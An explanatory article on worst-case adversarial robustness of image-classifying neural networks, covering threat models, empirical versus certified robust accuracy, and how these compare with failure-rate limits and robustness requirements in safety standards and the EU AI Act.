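# Worst-case adversarial robustness of neural networks and what safety standards require

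## What worst-case robustness means and how it is bounded

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training fits to examples. An image classifier, the kind of network that robustness researchers have studied most, uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. It can classify almost every ordinary test image correctly and still fail on an image that someone has changed very slightly to cause an error. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a network gives a wrong output. Worst-case robustness means that the network gives the right output under every alteration within those limits, including the most damaging one.

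Worst-case robustness matters most where a network does safety-related work, such as in a vehicle's perception system or software that reads medical scans. Safety standards for such systems typically limit how often a function may fail, or require evidence that it withstands hostile inputs. Research papers on neural networks mostly report percentages of a test set, so comparing their results with these requirements takes some care with definitions.

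### The first adversarial examples

The earliest cases involved spam filters, which spammers evade by rewording their messages. Researchers had analysed these attacks by 2004, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes. In 2013, two groups independently showed that trained classifiers in general, including neural networks, have the same weakness.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they let the attacker add keywords but not delete them. The attack used gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change that lowered the "malicious" score fastest. Against linear support vector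 machines, an older type of classifier, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker who had no access to the classifier and trained a substitute on only 100 files did nearly as well.

Neural networks at first seemed to resist the attack better. Their score is almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made the altered file more like legitimate files, the search resumed. The networks had seemed robust only because the first attack was weak, and researchers have mistaken weak attacks for evidence of robustness many times since.

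Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to class l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was visually hard to distinguish from the original. They also altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

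### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim that a network is robust is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the input image altogether.

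Researchers distinguish a white-box setting, where the attacker has the full network, including its weights, from black-box settings, where the attacker can at most send queries or see some of the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the rule in cryptography that a design should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything but the key. Szegedy and colleagues had already found a practical reason for this in 2013. They altered images of digits to fool one network, enlarged the alterations somewhat, and gave the altered digits to a second network trained on separate images. The second network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for digits with random noise of the same size.

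For images, the usual limit on the change is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed to an input, measured in a stated norm. If δ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, two norms are common:

- ℓ∞ norm: the largest change to any one pixel value, max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2 norm: the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust networks, fixed the budgets for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first budget lets an attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

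The two budgets permit different changes. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker move all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, lets an attacker move a single value by half its range. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and ε are reported with it.

Both budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same, and both are artificial. Real attackers rotate objects, put stickers on them or change the lighting, and no norm of this kind describes these changes well. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues think that a network that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, but that success under them does not imply success under realistic ones. This judgement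 is based on experience, not a theorem, but it explains why the field has kept a threat model that almost nobody considers realistic.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier f and N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

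robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

When ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy. At larger ε, robust accuracy can fall to zero even when clean accuracy is high. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, a network with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

Worst-case robustness is hard to establish because the condition must hold for every permitted change δ. Nobody can try all the permitted changes to an image, and computing the exact answer is intractable in general for networks of useful size. Researchers instead use attacks and mathematical proofs. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at one input, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on the altered image. A proof that covers the whole set of permitted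 changes shows that the network is robust at that input. If an attack or an attempted proof fails, the question remains open. For example, a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a given network, may return "unknown".

Each test input is therefore broken by an attack, proved robust or left undecided. The share the network classifies correctly under every attack tried is the empirical robust accuracy, an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that test set. The share proved correct under every allowed change is the certified robust accuracy, a lower bound.

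One network has both numbers on record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, a paper presented at a conference in 2020, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 in a way that makes later proofs easier. RobustBench lists it with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% empirical robust accuracy and 32.24% certified robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Out of 10,000 test images, that comes to:

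| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any alteration | 5,527 |
| Classified correctly, but an attack found a damaging change | 1,209 |
| Neither broken nor proved | 40 |
| Proved correct under every permitted change | 3,224 |

The true robust accuracy on this test set lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. The network is a historical example whose scores don't indicate what later networks reach, but it is useful because the gap between the bounds is so narrow. The gap was wider at first. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues ran, the network still classified 34.29% of the images correctly. AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses, later made it misclassify another 165 of those images.

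Either bound can be very loose if the attack or proof method used to compute it is weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports a CIFAR-10 network with an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 0.00% under the second. Results from proofs also vary widely with the method. Zhang and colleagues applied three proof methods to the same network, again at 8/255, and certified 26.66%, 17.32% and 8.56% of the test images.

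An attack experiment can refute a claim that a network meets a worst-case requirement, but it cannot establish the claim, however well the network does. The attacks show that the network in the table would fail a requirement of 40% robust accuracy, and the proofs show that it would meet a requirement of 30%. Whether it would meet a requirement of 32.5% is unknown.

Both bounds also hold only for one test set, a sample of 10,000 images. At an accuracy near 32%, the standard error in extending the result to all images of the same kind is about half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between the two bounds.

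### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Engineers usually test reliability by running a system under many ordinary or randomly disturbed conditions and counting the failures. This measures average-case reliability, and a simple calculation shows how far that can be from worst-case reliability.

Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-sized images. It multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses one class if the total score is positive and another if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the budget be 8/255 in ℓ∞. To push the score down as far as possible, an attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Provided no pixel value is too close to the end of its range, the score moves by

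(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

No other change within the budget moves the score further, so for this classifier the attack reaches the proven limit. A change within the budget can flip the sign of a positive score below 0.96, but not of one above 0.96.

Now replace the attacker with noise, drawn for each pixel value independently and evenly between −8/255 and +8/255. The average effect on the score is zero. Its standard deviation is

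0.01 × (8/255) × √(3,072/3) ≈ 0.01,

so the worst change moves the score 96 times as far as typical noise of the same maximum size. The attacker's small pushes all point the same way and their sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Random pushes mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with √n. The ratio is √(3n), which means that it gets worse with larger images: for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels it would be 672.

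For an image with a score of 0.05, random noise at the full budget would change the class about three times in ten million, a failure rate many engineers would consider excellent. An attacker can change the class every time by moving 1,276 of the image's 3,072 values by one step out of 255 each, an eighth of the change the budget allows per value.

The calculation follows *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Others had guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. In a test on handwritten 3s and 7s, a linear model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel value by 0.25 in the damaging direction. Deep networks are not linear, so the factor of 96 does not carry over to them directly.

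Szegedy and colleagues altered test images so that small digit-reading networks failed on 100% of them. Random noise of about the same size raised the error rate only from roughly 2% to between 2.2% and 2.6%. They suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, but said they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur.

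Other kinds of change behave similarly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compared simulated snow scattered at random over photographs with snowflakes placed by an optimiser. Light snow placed by the optimiser exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

More random testing is not a practical way to close the gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails, but an attacker can search for the failure deliberately.

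If no change within the budget can alter a prediction, random noise within the budget cannot alter it either. But good performance under noise puts no useful limit on what a deliberate search will find. A measured failure rate also depends on an assumption about which inputs will arrive and how often, and an attacker can break that assumption. Robust accuracy requires no such assumption about the changes, so it is not a failure rate. A robust accuracy of 32% does not mean that the network will fail on 68% of the images it processes in use.

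Stability is also different from correctness. A certificate is a computed guarantee that no change below a stated size alters the network's prediction at an input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that a certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is right. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is stable under any perturbation, but on ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times out of ten. Robust accuracy excludes such cases because it is computed only on test inputs whose correct label is known. In operation there are no labels to check against, so a network that misreads an unaltered image of a sign may have a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

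## The failure rates set by functional-safety standards

Robust accuracy is measured as a share of test inputs. Functional-safety standards, which deal with hazards from malfunctioning equipment, mostly limit dangerous failures per hour of operation or per occasion when a protective device has to act. Examples include the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 for industrial equipment, the hardware target of ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Comparing these limits with a network's errors requires knowing which failures the limits count.

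### Dangerous, random and systematic failures

The numerical limits apply only to dangerous failures, which leave a safety function unable to do its job. For example, a relay might cut the power to a saw when someone opens the guard. If the relay's contacts weld together, the saw keeps running with the guard open, which is a dangerous failure. If a wire in the relay's coil breaks and the contacts spring apart, the saw stops unnecessarily. Engineers call this a safe failure because it interrupts production but injures nobody.

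Whether a failure is dangerous depends on how the component is used. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* notes that a chip maker has to assume a use case before it can classify a chip's failures as safe or dangerous. This also applies to a perception network in a car. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

Engineers also distinguish failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from physical deterioration, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out capacitor. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of the same part fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate from past records. Texas Instruments (2020) points out that all electronics fail eventually, so designers can only detect these failures and limit their effects.

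Systematic failures result from errors in a system's specification and design, according to Ron Bell, a former chair of an international working group on functional safety, writing in the ILO Encyclopaedia. For example, a program that crashes whenever a sensor reading is exactly zero has a systematic fault. Every copy of the program crashes every time that reading occurs, so giving it a failure rate requires an estimate of how often the reading will be zero.

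Failures caused by adversarial examples are much more like software bugs than like the failure of a worn-out capacitor. An altered image that fools a network will normally fool it, and every copy with the same weights, every time. The only element of chance is whether the network encounters such an image.

### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission published its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), as a "basic safety publication", which means that committees for particular industries can base their own standards on it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The unit used for that range depends on how often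 the function has to act, with the dividing line at one demand a year according to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs.

| Level | On-demand operation: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High-demand or continuous operation: average dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
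| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A claim that a network "needs SIL 3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode of operation. The middle column applies to an emergency shutdown system that acts once in several years, and the right-hand column applies to a network that monitors the road continuously.

The limits apply to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the hourly values of all the components in the chain must be added together and the sum compared with the limit. If a sensor, a controller and a brake valve each fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, each is within the SIL 3 range, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ is in the SIL 2 range.

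For on-demand equipment, the required level also depends on the surroundings. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives it from the demand rate d and the tolerable hazard rate h. Suppose a reactor overheats once every five years (d = 0.2 a year) and its owner will tolerate one explosion every 10,000 years (h = 10⁻⁴ a year). The shutdown system may then fail on at most h/d = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, which is SIL 3. If the reactor overheats ten times a year instead, the same failure rate allows one explosion every 200 years.

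### The hardware target in ISO 26262

Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in a review for the US Department of Transportation, describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. ISO 26262 assigns each vehicle hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could happen, and whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

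People usually quote ISO 26262's target for the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which estimates how often such failures will violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer by itself". Texas Instruments lists the target for ASIL D as at most 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The target for ASIL B and C is 100 FIT.

The PMHF covers only random hardware failures, as its name indicates. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), a conference paper on the 2018 edition, describes its unit as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item. A car that runs for 10,000 hours at exactly 10⁻⁸ an hour would have a one in 10,000 chance of violating that safety goal through a hardware failure.

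ASIL D also allows at most 1% of the hardware's total failure rate to come from faults that violate the safety goal on their own, and at most 10% of the remainder to come from faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs. The 10 FIT figure is somewhat flexible. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published by In Compliance, describes the standard's targets as proposals and mentions an alternative method based on failure-rate classes.

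### The aviation figure for catastrophic failures

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough to certify. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. This average is the expected number of occurrences over the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours.

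The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from roughly dividing up an overall accident rate. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. Analysing every hazard to prove that an aircraft met this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The figure is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and the FAA explicitly does not treat it as a goal for the overall accident rate.

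Meeting 10⁻⁹ is also not enough. No single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe, except in rare cases where experienced engineers would agree that the failure could not occur. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculation that puts it below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. The FAA introduced the numbers to supplement engineering judgement about hazards it calls "statistically controllable", which do not include software mistakes.

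### Software and the development process

A program does not wear out, so historical failure rates of components can't be used to predict failures caused by its design mistakes. Testing could in principle estimate how often a program will receive an input that triggers a mistake, but at rates like 10⁻⁹ an hour the amount of testing needed is impractical. The standards instead require developers to follow a stricter process and produce more evidence as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

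Under the FAA guidance's definitions, a development error (a mistake in requirements, design or implementation) may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. For complex systems, where nobody can test every state, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the possible effects. Developers have to validate the requirements, verify that the design meets them, and keep faults contained.

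Airbus objected to draft European guidance that seemed to treat the assignment of a development assurance level as a safety objective. EASA, the European regulator, accepted part of the objection, but replied that for development errors the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A; no one calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹ for the software itself.

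Similarly, a safety function reaches SIL 3 under IEC 61508 only if its hardware meets the numerical limit, its architecture tolerates enough faults, and every device in it has a sufficient rating for the quality of its design process. The device with the lowest rating therefore limits the SIL of the whole function. According to *In Compliance*, developers following ISO 26262 prevent systematic failures through verification and validation, and deal with hardware failures through safety mechanisms and metrics.

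The ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ an hour therefore limits hardware failures, not misread images. A perception computer with reliable enough hardware could meet it while running a network that misreads one road sign in ten. The process requirements would still apply to the network's software, but they fit it poorly. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but nobody wrote the individual weights of a trained network to implement a requirement.

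A failure rate that society accepts for hardware faults can still be a reasonable yardstick for a neural network's errors, because a pedestrian is no better off if the car fails to detect her because of a network weight rather than a faulty capacitor. But applying 10⁻⁸ to a network's errors is an argument by analogy, and anyone who makes it has to show how an error relates to a dangerous failure.

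### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A system can be dangerous even when it has no fault. A camera facing a low sun may fail to show a white trailer against a bright sky, although the lens, chip and code all work as intended. ISO 26262 does not cover most such hazards. The scope text in BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing has malfunctioned.

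ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It concerns hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by a function that does not perform well enough in some situation. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as the low sun, and for scenarios in which they lead to harm. If a dangerous scenario is known at the start, the developer can change the design, restrict where the system may operate, or warn the driver. Testing has to find enough of the unknown scenarios for the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the 10 FIT target, so developers have to choose an acceptance criterion for their own system and justify it.

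In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) list insufficiencies of sensors and machine learning among the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, but note that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 is well suited to cases where a network misreads an unusual but genuine scene, but less suited to images that somebody altered to fool the network, because a triggering condition ordinarily comes from the road or the weather. Car makers deal with attackers mainly under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, while newer standards address AI directly.

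### From failures per hour to errors per frame

Suppose that a car's camera takes 30 frames a second and a network classifies each one. That makes 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour. If every misclassified frame were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour would allow

10⁻⁸ / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁴

errors per frame, or about one in 11 trillion frames. An ordinary image classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, like the CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench table, would make more than 5,600 errors in an hour at this frame rate. The comparison looks hopeless for the network, but it rests on an assumption that no real vehicle satisfies.

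Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so errors come in runs. If the network cannot recognise an overturned trailer, it may misread all 90 frames in which the trailer is visible over three seconds, but those errors amount to one dangerous event. Counting three-second scenes instead of frames gives 1,200 chances of failure an hour and a limit of about 8 × 10⁻¹² per scene.

Driving software also tracks objects over time. A tracker might, for example, lose an object only after the network has missed it in ten successive frames. If the misses were independent, each with probability p, the chance of such a run within an hour would be at most 108,000 × p¹⁰, so the network could miss the object in almost 5% of frames and stay within 10⁻⁸ an hour. If the misses always lasted for a whole three-second scene, the tracker would not help, and the network could miss the object in only one scene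 in 120 billion. A per-frame error rate alone cannot show which case applies. An adversarial sticker stays on its object from frame to frame, which pushes the errors towards the second case.

Many errors are harmless. Mistaking a van for a lorry or misreading a sign on a side road rarely changes what the car should do. If one misclassification in 10,000 were dangerous, the limit from the first calculation would rise to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame. But that ratio has to come from data on a particular vehicle and its roads, and it doesn't apply when an attacker can choose the error, because the attacker will choose a dangerous one.

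Other sensors may detect what the camera misses. If a radar detects the trailer, the car can brake even if the network misses it in the image, so the network's permitted failure rate can be higher than the car's. How much higher depends on whether the radar and the network fail independently. Under the FAA guidance, any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure.

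The IEC 61508 limit covers the complete safety function, so the network gets only part of it. If the designers allocate a tenth of the 10⁻⁸ to the camera's perception errors, every per-frame figure that assumes the full amount must be divided by ten.

### The missing attack rate

All of these calculations treat dangerous inputs as events with a frequency. For attacks, the hourly rate of dangerous failures would be

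attacks per hour × probability that an attack succeeds × probability that the resulting error is dangerous.

Robustness experiments help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but neither the network nor its test set shows how often attacks occur. If every attack succeeded and every resulting error were dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would hold only if each car met, on average, at most one attack in about 11,400 years of continuous driving.

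Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a capacitor fails or a road ices over, because neither responds to the design of the car. Attackers do respond to it, and they may ignore a system for years, then attack it every day once someone publishes a method that works. At 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have three dangerous failures annually. One altered sign on a road that a thousand of these cars use each day could cause more than three within an hour, if the alteration worked reliably and the error was dangerous. Because the same sign affects every car with the same network, these failures would also happen close together, unlike those of worn-out parts.

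The reactor calculation has the same weakness. Its SIL 3 requirement assumed one overheating in five years, and that assumption has no basis if a saboteur can make the reactor overheat at will. The FAA avoids the problem by excluding sabotage from its definition of external events, which includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes. The industry has separate documents on airworthiness security.

Security analysts in the car industry grade attacks by feasibility instead of frequency. Pavlitska and colleagues apply ISO/SAE 21434 to an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high because of the possible crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker must get physically close, and the resulting risk as high. These expert judgements help analysts decide what to fix first, but there is no way to convert "medium" into attacks per hour.

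A requirement can also avoid the need for an attack rate by assuming that an attack happens. Aviation already treats some natural conditions this way. When a manufacturer designs an aircraft to land in very low visibility, the FAA's guidance is normally to set the probability of encountering that condition to 1, rather than use a lower probability because the condition is rare. A similar requirement for attacks would limit how often the system fails when attacked, within a stated threat model. Robust accuracy can be compared with this kind of limit, but not with a limit on failures per hour.

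## What AI standards, laws and developers' frameworks ask about hostile inputs

A requirement for robustness to attack has to state what the attacker may do and how well the system must perform under that attack. For an image classifier, the simplest such requirement would be a minimum robust accuracy at a stated ε, such as 60% at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Standards bodies, the European Union and the largest AI developers have all written documents on hostile inputs, but none of the main ones appears to set such a minimum. Most require a developer to assess robustness and argue that the result is good enough. Others call for an "appropriate" or "sufficient" level, which someone then has to interpret.

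### Robustness assessment in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is the only international series devoted to assessing the robustness of neural networks. Like other standards, it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical methods, is a draft circulated for comment. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and its text may still change.

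Under part 2, a developer first describes a domain, which is a set of inputs, and then states the property that must hold for all of them. For classifiers the standard recommends stability, which means the output stays the same for every input in the domain. In one of its examples, a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a car must also classify every rotation of that photograph by up to 5 degrees as "car". A verifier then returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

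This is a worst-case requirement in form, because a stability criterion has to hold throughout the domain, not only on a set of examples. But the developer chooses the domain, so a proof for rotations of up to half a degree complies with the method just as a proof for up to 5 degrees does. The same is true of a proof for ε = 1/255 instead of 8/255.

The 5-degree property is also local, meaning that it concerns one photograph, so a proof for that photograph gives no guarantee for any other. A developer who proved stability for a third of a test set would still have to decide whether that was enough. A global property holds for all possible inputs. According to the standard, global properties are easier to specify where each input has a meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, than where the inputs are individual pixels.

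The draft of part 3 comes closer to setting a pass mark. The developer must specify the disturbances that the network should withstand, set thresholds before the assessment, and justify them in writing. After release, the developer must regularly collect data from use and test the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. The draft also recommends rechecking robustness when engineers convert a network to less precise arithmetic so that it runs on a particular chip.

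The draft lets the developer choose the thresholds and postpone setting them. If the developer sets none at the start, the draft calls for one during design, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer could therefore measure what the network already achieves and set the threshold just below it, and the only safeguard against this is the written justification.

For adversarial examples, the draft suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, which is 100% minus the empirical robust accuracy. It names two attacks that a developer can use: the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction that increases the model's loss, and projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps. The clause is two sentences long and does not require an adaptive attack or any minimum effort from the attacker.

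Whether a network passes can depend on which attack is used to test it. If the maximum misclassification rate were 66%, the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained would pass under their own attack (65.71%) and fail under AutoAttack (67.36%). The gap between attacks can be far wider, as Croce and Hein's example showed.

Another measure in the draft is the drop in performance between normal and disturbed inputs. A smaller drop counts as more robust. On this measure, a network with 45% clean accuracy and 33% robust accuracy (a drop of 12 points) does better than one with 90% and 60% (a drop of 30 points), although the second withstands the attack on nearly twice as many images. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no drop. A threshold on the drop therefore needs a second threshold on accuracy.

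The draft also allows a developer to estimate the probability that a disturbance makes the network fail, and compare it with a critical probability chosen in advance. If the disturbances are random, a network could stay below a critical probability of one in a million and still fail under every deliberate attack, as the calculation for a linear classifier showed. The draft states that these estimates, unlike formal proofs, are not "sound", meaning that they guarantee nothing about untested inputs.

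### Road vehicles and industrial equipment

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors or hardware errors. It is meant to help manufacturers build a convincing argument that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

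ISO's contents list shows that PAS 8800 has sections on quantitative targets and on the design of thresholds, but the manufacturer must supply the numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets, and assigned them to the AI component. This division is the step from failures per hour to errors per frame. The paper also argues that existing standards do not provide it for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

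PAS 8800 supplies a procedure for setting the AI's safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving them from several sources, including the intended function, the range of inputs, hazard analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation. Pavlitska and colleagues call PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and note that it recommends robustness testing and redundancy.

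Developers can also change the requirements after setting them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating how much charge a battery holds, notes that they may need to do this if the AI system cannot meet the requirements. This is reasonable if they also restrict where the car may drive or add another sensor, but only lowering the target does not make the car any safer.

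ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is more explicit about attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the problems of deep networks and requires rigorous justification for every safety claim. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

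ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main document on the functional safety of AI outside the car industry. It sorts AI technology into classes according to whether engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards. Class I technology fits those standards as it is, Class II needs additional measures, and no known set of measures is sufficient for Class III. A large vision network hardly fits Class I, because reviewers cannot trace its weights to requirements.

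Pavlitska and colleagues find that the safety properties listed in TR 5469 describe high-level concerns about a system more than the behavior of deep networks. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

### Machine learning in aviation

EASA's concept paper on machine learning guides companies that apply for approval but is not a regulation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes its demands. The concept paper extends the usual sequence of aviation development with separate stages for training a network and verifying what it has learned. Applicants must check the network against a formal specification and provide evidence that it behaves stably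 and robustly across its whole operational design domain (the range of conditions in which it may operate), including rare combinations of conditions.

Applicants must also give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data its developers used. The applicant calculates these bounds for a particular network, and they usually concern average performance on inputs from an assumed source. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption, so a network could have a tight generalisation bound and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

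Christensen and colleagues conclude from the concept paper that statistical testing alone is not enough, since no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every input in a large domain. Engineers have so far shown that machine learning can fit the conventional aviation process only up to development assurance Level C, the middle of five levels, and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs. Christensen and colleagues see a need for AI-specific methods at Level A, which applies where an error could be catastrophic.

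Aviation rules for AI are still developing. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal for AI. A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has also been writing AS6983, an industry standard for developing machine learning for aircraft.

### The "appropriate" level in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples", the article's term for inputs designed to make the model err.

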